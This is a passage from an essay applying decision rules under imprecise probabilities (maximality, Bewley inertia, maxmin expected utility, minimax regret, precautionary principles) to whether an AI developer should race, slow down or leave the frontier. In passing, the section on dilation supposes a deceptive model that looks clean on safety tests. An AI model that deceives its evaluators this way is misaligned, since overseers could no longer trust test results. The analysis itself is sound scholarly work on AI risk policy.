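The freeze beats leaving when the hard world is unlikely and beats pacing when it is likely, so it passes the maximality test. But it is not the best option under any probability in the range, so it is not E-admissible. A developer that tossed a fair coin to choose between pacing and leaving would expect 88.5, 55 and 19 in the three worlds, which beats the freeze in each. Troffaes gives a similar argument, using bets on a coin, as a reason to prefer E-admissibility. The difference between the tests matters in practice because a board split between pacing and leaving might well compromise on the freeze, and maximality would not rule it out.

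Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, sees a drawback in E-admissibility too. Under this rule, an option can be permissible against each alternative separately but impermissible when all of them are available. The freeze is an example. The drawback seems minor here, because the better mixture becomes possible only when the third option is added.

### Keeping the status quo

Neither rule settles whether a developer should choose pacing or leaving when *s* is 25. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed filling such gaps with a rule often called *inertia*, which keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every member of the set.

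With the same payoffs and credal set, the policy this rule supports depends on where the developer starts. If it is going at full speed, it should switch to pacing, the only change that is better under every member of the set. If it is already pacing, it should continue, and it would never leave the frontier, however high *s* was on the 100-point scale. If it builds no frontier systems, it should stay out, because pacing is not better than staying out under every member. It would enter only if *s* were below 17.

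Bewley assumed that there is a status quo, as there usually is in a market for apples or bonds. With AI, the status quo could be either continued development or a world without superhuman AI. Development is already under way, with staff and contracts in place, so continuing looks like the default. But if the status quo means the current state of the world, building superhuman AI is a departure from it. Anthropic places the burden of proof on those who think the pessimistic scenario is false, which fits better with this second reading.

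For a single developer, the first reading is more natural, because leaving doesn't preserve a world without the technology if rivals keep building it. A government deciding whether to license a more capable generation of models is in a different position, since refusing might keep things as they are, at least within its borders. Still, it is hard to see why either starting point should count as a reason to stay there. If continued development is the default, a company can strengthen its case by starting before anyone objects. Inertia can stop a decision-maker from switching back and forth between options it cannot rank, but it does not justify the original choice.

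### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. In his example, someone offers you two bets on rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets makes you $5 richer for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

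If you have an exact probability of rain, you never refuse both bets. You accept A if you think rain is less than 60 percent likely and B if you think it is more than 40 percent likely, and at least one of these is always true. But if your probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent, A's expected value ranges from a $12.50 gain to a $5 loss, and B's from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. Maximality then permits you to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to give up the certain $5 you would gain by accepting both.

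The same thing could happen to a government. Suppose it considers two projects a year apart, and the chance that alignment is hard stays between 10 and 60 percent. An emergency shutdown system gains 14 points if alignment is hard and loses 10 if it isn't. A programme to deploy AI faster in hospitals loses 10 points if alignment is hard and gains 14 if it isn't. The government may reasonably refuse each project, though together they would have gained 4 points whether or not alignment was hard.

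Elga considers several responses. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, but then the range serves no purpose. Another is to let the refusal of A narrow your probabilities, which means becoming more confident of rain because you turned down a bet. You could also plan to accept B if you refuse A, or judge the two refusals together as an irrational sequence. Elga replies that when you are offered B, its consequences are the same whether or not you were offered A, so if you care only about money, your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

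Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, later conceded that maxmin expected utility, which picks the option with the highest worst expected value in the set, escapes his argument if the chooser thinks ahead. But this rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes that Elga's principle about sequences of choices favours exact probabilities at all. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They are willing to defend rules that permit refusing both bets.

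That last defence is hard to accept when the chooser knows about both bets. But a government, unlike Elga's lone gambler, can vote on both projects as one package. Accepting both then beats accepting neither under every probability function in the set, so maximality rules out refusing both. Elga's argument still applies to agencies that assess proposals one at a time, which gives them a good reason to assess proposals together.

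Even a developer persuaded by Elga's argument for exact probabilities would not know which number between 10 and 60 percent to use. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence could have different exact probabilities.

### Arbitrary bounds

Someone who refuses to say "35 percent" because it is falsely precise has to explain why "10 to 60 percent" is any better, with two exact numbers instead of one. The bounds matter, as these variations show:

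| Chance that alignment is hard | Only pacing is permissible if *s* is below | Only leaving is permissible if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10–60% | 17.0 | No possible value |
| 10–90% | 9.5 | No possible value |
| 20–50% | 21.5 | 62.0 |
| 30–40% | 28.3 | 39.5 |

If the upper bound is 90 percent, leaving becomes permissible even at the starting value of 10. A developer therefore has a motive to call 90 percent unreasonable if it wants to stay, or to include it if it wants to keep every option open.

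One could treat the bounds themselves as uncertain, and then the bounds on those bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues on pragmatic grounds that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires. Similarly, a physicist can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating the path of a cannonball but has to include it when predicting the tides.

A more useful reply for policy is to work backwards from the decision. Pacing and leaving are equally good when *p* = 13.5/(*s* + 5.5), which is about 44 percent at *s* = 25. The developer then needs to know whether the evidence rules out chances above 44 percent, or chances below it, but not whether its range ends at 58 or 63 percent. People may still disagree about which side of 44 percent the chance is on, but that disagreement clearly bears on the choice.

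### Evidence that widens the range, or leaves it alone

New evidence can also widen the range of probabilities in a credal set, a strange effect called *dilation*. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other. They put whichever is true on the heads side and use paint to hide which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50 percent, while your probability for the claim runs from 0 to 100 percent. The coin then lands with the claim facing up, which means it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your probability of heads now also runs from 0 to 100 percent. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

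Safety tests could have this effect. A developer might put the chance that alignment is hard at exactly 35 percent but not know how to read its test. A clean result might be four times as likely if alignment is tractable, or four times as likely if it is hard, because only a deceptive model would look so clean. After a clean result, the developer's probability that alignment is hard becomes a range from 12 to 68 percent. If an alarming result is ambiguous in the same way, the developer ends up with that range whatever the test shows.

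White sees dilation as a sign that imprecise probabilities are flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that each member of the set updates sensibly, and that a group of people with different opinions about the hidden claim would split in the same way. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore two repairs: changing the updating rule and excluding the sets that dilate. In the testing example, the wide range seems right, since the developer doesn't know what it has learned. But free information can then leave a decision-maker with fewer firm preferences than before, which is awkward for anyone who plans to wait for more tests.

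*Belief inertia*, which is unrelated to Bewley's rule, is the opposite problem. A range from 0 to 100 percent stays that wide after any amount of ordinary evidence, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability in the range. Moving the bounds slightly inwards fixes this. For example, after five independent test results that are each four times as likely in the hard world, a range that started at 1 to 99 percent lies entirely above 91 percent.

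But then somebody has to exclude the extremes, and it isn't obvious that the evidence does so. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that belief inertia is a general problem for people who want their set of probabilities to contain everything compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoid it. Evidence can move the range of 10 to 60 percent, and three alarming results of the same kind would raise it to between 88 and 99 percent. This is possible only because the bounds exclude the extremes, which again raises the question of who chose them.

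### Cluelessness about pausing and continuing

So far the payoffs have been fixed and only the chance of the hard world has varied. Mogensen thinks an honest account of our ignorance would allow for much more uncertainty. He compares two charities, one that distributes bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bed nets do more direct good because they save lives. Saving lives also affects population size, economic growth and the environment, and each of these could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. If the far future counts, even a tiny change in that risk outweighs the lives saved directly. Mogensen concludes that some member of a reasonable credal set will favour the wish-granting charity, and under maximality a donor may then choose either.

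He is also sceptical that maximality would make work on the dangers of AI obligatory, because nobody has good evidence that such work succeeds, even though it aims at the far future directly.

Anthony DiGiovanni developed this argument in 2025, adding that nobody has thought of many of the consequences that matter. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* sets out his example of choosing whether to pause AI development or continue it. A pause gives safety research and governments time to catch up. But reckless developers may ignore it, and careful ones may accumulate unreleased work that all comes out at once when the pause ends. DiGiovanni concludes that, on impartial grounds, we have no justified reason to prefer either option.

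In the running example, a small change in one payoff is enough to produce this result, without any exotic consequences in the distant future. Pacing's payoff of 65 in the middling world assumed that no less careful rival overtook the developer. If the evidence allows that payoff to fall below about 57, full speed beats pacing under the 10 percent member, and the members no longer all favor slowing down.

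*From Cluelessness to Clarity* responds by changing the rule and comparing the worst outcomes of pausing and continuing, but this still ends in a tie, since a misaligned system could get loose either way. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* instead looks for a way to show that one option is better justified when maximality doesn't decide between them. A commenter doubts that a credal set contains any usable information beyond what its members agree on. The doubt seems fair for the simplest version of the idea, counting members. At *s* = 25, pacing wins across 69 percent of the range from 10 to 60. But counting this way gives equal stretches of the range equal weight, and the developer adopted a set because it had no basis for weights.

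*The Train to Arbitraryland* questions where suspension of judgment should begin. People clearly can trust their best guesses about some decisions, and anyone would be justified in not pressing a button guaranteed to cause a catastrophe overall. It is unclear what separates such cases from the ones where DiGiovanni thinks judgment must stop. He therefore has to show that pausing is a case where it must stop, although this argument does not prove that it isn't one.

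A decision-maker can also limit which effects to consider. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about local goals in familiar domains without foreseeing everything. A government that considers mainly its own citizens over the next few decades leaves out most of the effects Mogensen's argument depends on. Frontier AI is hardly a familiar domain, so the probability ranges will remain wide, but they needn't account for every possible effect on the next million years.

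Mogensen admits that he cannot prove a rational person's probabilities must be as spread out as his argument requires, and he relies largely on intuition for this claim. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which causes deserve priority, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how much we don't know.

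## Choosing by the worst case

When *s* is 17 or more, maximality allows the developer to either pace or leave. A board that has to vote needs a rule that picks one, and a cautious board might compare how badly each could turn out.

The simplest rule of this kind is *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The chooser finds the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, ignoring probabilities. If *v*(*a*, *w*) is the payoff of option *a* in world *w*, that means picking the *a* with the highest value of

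min<sub>*w*</sub> *v*(*a*, *w*).

In the running example, the worst payoff is 5 for full speed, 8 for pacing and *s* for leaving (unless *s* is above 45, when leaving has its lowest payoff in the middling world). A maximin developer therefore leaves whenever *s* exceeds 8. It would leave at the starting value of 10, even though pacing's expected value was eight points higher in the baseline.

A maximin developer would still leave at *s* = 9 even if pacing scored a perfect 100 in both of the other two worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simpler case. One option scores 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and the other scores 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option, which gives up eight points in the first scenario to gain one in the second. This choice would be absurd if the first scenario were 99 percent likely.

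### The worst probability instead of the worst world

Under maximin, a world counts fully if it is possible at all. *Maxmin expected utility* uses the credal set instead. The chooser works out each option's expected value under every member of the set, notes the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In symbols, this is the *a* with the highest value of

min<sub>*P* in *C*</sub> *E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*a*).

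If the chance of the hard world is between 10 and 60 percent, all three options do worst at 60 percent. At *s* = 10, their lowest expected values are 36.2 for pacing, 33 for full speed and 32 for leaving, so the developer paces. It leaves only if *s* exceeds 17.

The threshold is higher than maximin's because the easy and middling worlds still affect the choice. Pacing beats leaving in those worlds by 13.5 points on average. When the hard world has a 60 percent chance, the other two have a combined chance of 40 percent, which gives pacing a lead of 5.4 points. Leaving's advantage over pacing in the hard world is *s* − 8, so leaving is better overall only if 0.6(*s* − 8) exceeds 5.4. If the top of the range rises to 100 percent, the threshold falls to 8, as under maximin. Maximin is therefore the special case in which the chooser cannot exclude a 100 percent chance that alignment is hard.

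The bottom of the range has no effect here. A range of 50 to 60 percent gives the same threshold as a range of 10 to 60 percent, so people who disagree about the policy need to argue only about the top end.

### The axioms and Ellsberg's urns

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, showed what sort of preferences amount to following this rule. They used six conditions, or axioms:

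- The person can rank any two options, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.
- A preference between two options survives mixing both, in the same proportions, with the same sure payoff.
- A small enough chance of something much better or much worse does not reverse a preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every world is at least as good overall.
- If two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.
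- The person is not indifferent between all options.

Someone who satisfies the first five axioms ranks options as if by their lowest expected value over some set of probabilities. If the person also satisfies the sixth, only one closed, convex set of probabilities fits their choices.

Expected-value theory has a stronger version of the second axiom, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option, including an uncertain one. Ellsberg's results show why someone might reject this requirement. In the version Gilboa and Schmeidler use, urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and an urn and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People are typically indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability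 fits these choices, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies that each has a 50 percent chance, which would make urn B as good as urn A.

But suppose the player's credal set allows anything from 40 to 60 black balls in urn B. The lowest expected winnings are then $40 for either colour from urn B and $50 from urn A. (The player who compared the lowest chances of winning in the 90-ball problem was following the same rule.)

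Urn B also illustrates the fifth axiom, *uncertainty aversion*. If the player tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, the chance of winning is 50 percent whatever the urn contains. This hedge raises the lowest expected winnings from $40 to $50. In expected-value theory, mixing two equally good bets never produces a better one.

The theorem describes how a person behaves, so it cannot show where the person's set came from. A wide set might reflect thin evidence or a cautious temperament. It doesn't follow that a developer should take the minimum over all the probabilities its evidence leaves open. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem and the axioms support Wald's rule. They quote Wald's view that the rule seems "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when the experimenter has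 no prior probabilities. This is a modest claim about an experimenter without priors, whereas a developer with a range of 10 to 60 percent has some information.

### Less extreme rules

A developer may want to give bad outcomes extra weight without giving them all the weight. *Alpha-maxmin*, which builds on a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages an option's lowest and highest expected values over the set:

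*α* × lowest + (1 − *α*) × highest.

An *α* of 1 gives maxmin expected utility, and a lower *α* is more optimistic. At *s* = 25, pacing's expected value runs from 36.2 to 71.5 and leaving's from 41 to 61, so the developer leaves only if *α* is above about 0.69. All the options get steadily worse as the hard world becomes more likely, so averaging the two ends of each range gives the same result as using a single probability of 0.1 + 0.5*α* for the hard world. An *α* of 0.69 corresponds to the 44 percent at which pacing and leaving tied before. The developer therefore has to defend a value of *α*, even though it adopted a set of probabilities because it could not defend a single one.

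*Smooth ambiguity*, which the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, gives each member of the set a weight *μ*(*P*) and passes its expected value through a curve *φ* before averaging. An option's score is the sum of all the

*μ*(*P*) × *φ*(*E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*a*)).

If *φ* is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If *φ* flattens as it rises, an option loses more from doing badly under one member than it gains from doing equally well under another. The more sharply *φ* bends, the closer the results come to maxmin expected utility. For example, if the developer gives equal weight to 10 and 60 percent and uses the logarithm for *φ*, leaving beats pacing when *s* exceeds 27.1.

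Extra caution can be reasonable even when the odds are known. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule that starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least the improved payoff. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². If each cell of the table is treated as a single outcome, pacing then scores 8 + 57*r*(0.65) + 27*r*(0.325) = 34.9 in the baseline. Leaving scores higher when *s* exceeds 20.3.

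| Rule | Leaving beats pacing if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Expected value, 35% chance of the hard world | 33.1 |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithmic curve | 27.1 |
| Alpha-maxmin, *α* = 0.75 | 22.9 |
| Buchak's rule, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 20.3 |
| Maxmin expected utility, 10–60% | 17.0 |
| Maximin | 8.0 |

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable when people choose for themselves, so a student may prefer either a safe career in law or a risky one in music. But when people decide for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, she thinks they should assume those others are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Buchak applies this rule to climate policy, where nobody can ask the future people who will live with the results. The rule fits frontier AI at least as well, since a developer takes risks on behalf of nearly everyone alive.

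In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of caution supports a precautionary principle better than an aversion to unknown odds does. A practical reason to agree is that a case for caution based on ignorance weakens once someone produces a credible probability, even a very high one.

### When every option can end in catastrophe

Maximin can't choose between options whose worst payoffs are equal. A developer that is pessimistic about both alignment and its rivals could face this problem, because it expects that somebody will build a fatal system in the hard world whatever the developer does. All three payoffs in that world are then 0.

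A variant called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst payoffs. These are 65 for pacing, 55 for full speed and 45 for leaving, so the developer chooses pacing. Maxmin expected utility needs no tie-break, because the other worlds have a 40 percent chance even under the most pessimistic probability distribution in the set. The lowest expected values are 31.4 for pacing, 30 for full speed and 26 for leaving.

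To avoid such ties, a maximin chooser has to be strict about which worlds count as possible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that decision theory doesn't explain how to decide this. The chooser will wrongly reject some options if the list of worlds is too short and wrongly keep some if it is too long. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each world a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one.

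Dominitz and Manski show that maximin can go wrong when it is combined with this idea in the obvious way, by multiplying each payoff by the world's degree of membership. Multiplying by a small number makes a payoff look bad, so a far-fetched world can become the worst case. In the running example with *s* at 10, suppose the developer gives the easy world a membership of only 0.05 and the other two worlds 1. The payoffs in the easy world shrink to 4.75 for full speed, 4.6 for pacing and 4.25 for leaving. These are now the lowest payoffs for each option, so maximin selects full speed. The developer would be choosing the best option for a world it had almost ruled out. Weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret do not have this flaw.

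### Two worst cases

So far every option has done worst when alignment is most likely to be hard. Leaving could also go badly in the easy world, if it lets an authoritarian rival win the race. Because alignment is easy in that world, the rival's government would have powerful systems that do what it wants and might use them to stay in power indefinitely. Suppose this lowers the payoff from leaving in the easy world from 85 to 20.

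Leaving's expected value is now 32.5(1 − *p*) + *sp*, where *p* is the chance of the hard world. If *s* is above 32.5, leaving does better as the hard world becomes more likely, so its worst case moves from *p* = 60 percent to *p* = 10 percent, where it is worth 29.25 + 0.1*s*. Pacing still does worst at 60 percent, where it is worth 36.2. Leaving therefore wins only if *s* exceeds 69.5, instead of 17.

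The threshold now depends heavily on the bottom of the range, and would be 51 if the bottom were 20 percent. Maximin gives the same answer as before. Leaving's worst payoff is now at most 20, but that limit is still above pacing's 8, so a maximin developer leaves as soon as *s* exceeds 8 and accepts the authoritarian victory.

A payoff of 20 assumes that the rival is certain to win if the developer leaves. The threshold is much lower if there is some doubt about that:

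| Chance that leaving hands victory to the rival | Leaving's payoff in the easy world | Leaving wins if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 27.8 |
| 90% | 26.5 | 40.3 |
| 100% | 20 | 69.5 |

So a developer who cites this danger as a reason to stay should say how likely it is. If it has no idea, under maxmin expected utility it must treat the rival's victory as certain, which seems too convenient for a company that wants to stay anyway. But an authoritarian victory would probably lower leaving's payoff in the middling world too. If that payoff fell from 45 to below about 38, and leaving's payoff in the easy world were 20, leaving could not be the best choice at any value of *s*.

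The hedging axiom also looks strange when options have competing worst cases. At *s* = 60, with leaving's payoff in the easy world at 20, the lowest expected values are 36.2 for pacing and about 35.3 for leaving. A fair coin toss between them has a lowest expected value of 42.6, so the rule ranks the toss above either option. But if the coin lands on leaving and the developer applies the rule again, pacing will rank higher. The hedge therefore works only if the developer can commit to following the result of the toss, and it is hard to imagine a board defending that decision in public.

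### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Precautionary principles apply similar reasoning to law and policy. Many supporters have in mind cases like asbestos, where regulators waited so long for proof of harm that they could no longer prevent much of it. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when the science is unsettled, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as Anthropic does with the pessimistic scenario.

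Neither statement specifies how much to give up for safety. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version based on maximin. Drawing on John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice, Gardiner argued that the rule is reasonable under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
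- The chooser cares relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is an everyday example, because customers pay a premium they can afford to avoid a loss they could not bear. These conditions exclude the choice between an option with payoffs of 7 and 6 and one with payoffs of 15 and 5, unless a payoff of 5 would be a disaster and a payoff of 6 would not.

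*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that one principle can capture what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. They may do so for ordinary caution, but a developer deciding whether to leave the frontier still needs a way to compare its options.

### Sunstein's objections

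The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised several objections to precautionary principles and to maximin. The best known is that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. If regulators must act against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, the principle forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks.

Defenders reply that most precautionary principles cover only severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works for asbestos but is weaker for AI, where one path might lead to extinction and the other to permanent tyranny, both severe harms. A chooser who can say how much worse one is than the other can still decide. With scores of 0 for extinction and 20 for tyranny, maxmin expected utility gave a definite answer. But that answer depends on the 20, and people will disagree about that number for moral reasons,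 so more research on AI won't settle the disagreement.

Sunstein also notes that Gardiner's conditions can make the principle trivial, because people who care little about the gains should obviously avoid the catastrophe. In real disputes, however, the precaution is expensive. A society that spent heavily to remove each of many hazards of unknown probability could ruin itself and have nothing left to spend on dangers that are 90 percent likely.

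Both points are fair, but the conclusion is less trivial than it seems, because officials often treat missing probabilities as a reason to wait. The philosopher Daniel Steel interprets the weak principle as barring regulators from using any decision rule that leads to inaction whenever the evidence is uncertain. That excludes ordinary cost-benefit analysis when nobody has usable probabilities. Requiring threats to be realistic shortens the list of hazards, though perhaps not by enough to make every precaution affordable.

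Sunstein rejects the common criticism that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Economists made this criticism of Rawls, arguing that people would accept a tiny chance of a terrible outcome for a large enough gain. Sunstein answers that under pure Knightian uncertainty nobody knows that the chance is tiny. He allows that the criticism can succeed when people know some limits on the probability, as the developer in the running example does. Maxmin expected utility avoids much of the problem because it uses those limits.

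Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty occurs in regulation, though fairly rarely, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for estimating the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years. For such cases, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is without a precaution than with it, and how much we would give up by taking the precaution. He finds strong protective measures reasonable when the difference between the worst cases is large and the sacrifice is moderate. This is close to Gardiner's view, except that Sunstein makes this comparison instead of requiring that people care little about gains.

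### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Estimates of the chance that alignment is very hard are about as insecure as Gardiner's first condition requires. Even a developer willing to defend a range of 10 to 60 percent cannot say much about where in that range the chance lies. The threat also seems realistic enough, given how many researchers at the leading laboratories take it seriously. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts it among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that states still have a duty under human rights law to act on it. An authoritarian victory is also realistic, so requiring threats to be realistic does not rule out the competing worst case.

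People disagree more about the gains. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that rejecting an alignment method that would have worked causes a comparatively small loss, because it delays safe AI, while trusting one that fails causes an astronomically large loss. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes AI's benefits as too great to forgo, but denies that they justify delaying regulation. These positions are compatible if precaution means getting AI later, but conflict if it means never building it.

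The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. The rejected options must be terrible, and the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. Otherwise the chooser has given something up and is still exposed to disaster. A single developer that leaves at *s* = 10 has secured a minimum of 10 on a scale where 0 is catastrophe, which few people would call acceptable. The developer does come close to meeting the condition about gains, since rivals will supply most of AI's benefits without it, but they will also supply most of the danger.

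A worldwide halt has the opposite problem. It could guarantee a tolerable minimum if everyone obeyed it, but the world would forgo whatever advanced AI would have brought. Whether people should care little about that loss depends on how they value an ordinary human future. In Jones's model with a ceiling on the value of consumption, a world that never builds advanced AI scored about 95 out of 100, so a halt gives up little and all of Gardiner's conditions hold. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, the same world scored 3, so the minimum is unacceptable and the sacrifice is large.

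## Choosing by regret and by acceptable performance

At *s* = 10, a maximin developer leaves the frontier to gain two points in the hard world, and gives up 20 points in the middling one. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that compares such gains and losses directly, also without probabilities. An option's *regret* in a given world is the gap between its payoff there and the best payoff that any option offers there. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which means the *a* with the lowest value of

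max<sub>*w*</sub> [max<sub>*b*</sub> *v*(*b*, *w*) − *v*(*a*, *w*)].

At *s* = 10, the best payoffs in the three worlds are 95, 65 and 10, so the regrets are:

| Option | Easy | Middling | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at full speed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Stay but pace | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave the frontier | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Pacing has a much smaller largest regret than leaving. Pacing's regret in the hard world is *s* − 8, which rises with *s*, while leaving's largest regret stays at 20. Leaving is therefore the better choice by this rule only when *s* exceeds 28, a threshold much closer to the baseline's 33 than to maximin's 8.

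Minimax regret is also sensitive to dangers that do not affect the choice under maximin. If leaving lets an authoritarian rival win and scores only 20 in the easy world, its regret there is 75, and minimax regret favors leaving only if *s* exceeds 83, while the threshold under maximin is still 8.

A developer with a credal set can apply the same idea to expected values. It calculates how far each option falls short of the best one under each member of the set, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the probability of the hard world ranges from 10 to 60 percent, leaving has its largest shortfall at 10 percent and pacing at 60 percent. These shortfalls are equal when *s* is 33.1, which is the baseline threshold. Because expected values are linear in the probability of the hard world, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, 35 percent. A developer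 that adopted the range because it could not defend 35 percent would therefore still act as if it believed that figure.

### Why middle courses do well

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a planner facing one disaster scenario in which every option does badly. Maximin picks the option that is least bad in the disaster, even if the options differ little there and greatly everywhere else. Regret measures only the differences between options within each scenario, so a disaster that no option can do much about has little influence on the choice.

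This favours options that are never far from the best. Suppose *s* is 30 and the developer can also choose the freeze described earlier, in which it trains nothing more capable than its current models. The freeze has payoffs of 87, 54 and 18.

| Option | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at full speed | 5 | 25 |
| Stay but pace | 8 | 22 |
| Leave the frontier | 30 | 20 |
| Freeze | 18 | 12 |

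Maximin favours leaving, while minimax regret favours the freeze. The freeze is not the best option in any of the three worlds, but it is never more than 12 points behind the best one. This may appeal to a board that wants to avoid an outcome it would find very hard to justify afterwards. But as the earlier coin toss showed, no assignment of probabilities makes the freeze the best choice. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example in response to the claim that minimax rules roughly amount to treating all scenarios as equally likely.

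They also tested the two rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329, only about 4 percent lower, when they minimised the worst regret.

### An option that nobody chooses

Regret depends on the best available payoff, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose *s* is 10 again, and a government advising the developer adds a worldwide halt to the list. The halt scores the same in every world, say 45, because the difficulty of alignment doesn't matter if nobody builds the technology.

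| Option | Largest regret without the halt on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at full speed | 10 | 40 |
| Stay but pace | 3 | 37 |
| Leave the frontier | 20 | 35 |
| Worldwide halt | – | 50 |

The halt has the largest regret, so it is not chosen. But adding it to the list changes the choice from pacing to leaving, even though the payoffs of both stay the same. With the halt available, all three original options have very large regret in the hard world, and leaving wins because its regret there is two points lower, which is the same mistake that came from using maximin.

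The obvious remedy is to list only options the chooser can take. A single developer can't order a worldwide halt, so the halt doesn't belong on its list. A government might be able to negotiate one, so it is less clear whether the halt belongs on its list, and the recommendation could depend on how optimistic its diplomats are.

People can also exploit this dependence on the menu. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a decoy with suitable costs can make any option win, provided that option is the sole best in at least one scenario. They worry about planners who choose between projects that companies propose. This is a practical concern because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start. An AI company could submit a plan with a spectacular payoff in one world, expecting the government to reject it but to judge the other plans more harshly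 because of it. A fixed scale limits such tricks. In the running example, no decoy could make full speed beat pacing on a scale that stops at 100.

Anderson and Zachary show that, given at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets is sensitive to irrelevant options unless it amounts to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Comparing options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because minimax regret can then rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

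A related difficulty affects agencies that assess projects separately. In another of their examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario, and skipping either costs 4 in the other scenario. The regrets here equal the costs. An agency that assesses each project alone will approve both, because a worst case of 3 is better than one of 4. Considered together, however, doing both has a worst case of 6, doing neither has one of 8, and doing just one has one of 4. The agency should therefore approve only one of the two identical projects, as a hedge between the scenarios.

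### Can a dangerous choice be divided?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the case for such hedges. A health planner must choose between treatments A and B for a population, and knows only upper and lower bounds on how well each works. If everyone must receive the same treatment, either choice may turn out to be wrong. If the planner can divide the population, maximin still gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound, but minimax regret divides them. Let *M*<sub>A</sub> be the most by which A could turn out better than B, and *M*<sub>B</sub> the most by which B could turn out better than A. The share that should receive B is

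*M*<sub>B</sub> / (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

Some patients will certainly get the worse treatment, but the planner avoids giving it to everybody.

The largest regret is then *M*<sub>A</sub>*M*<sub>B</sub> / (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>), according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), which derives the same formula for a planner who chooses at random. For a planner who neither divides nor randomises, it is the smaller of *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub>. Diversifying can therefore cut the largest regret by at most half, and does so when the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

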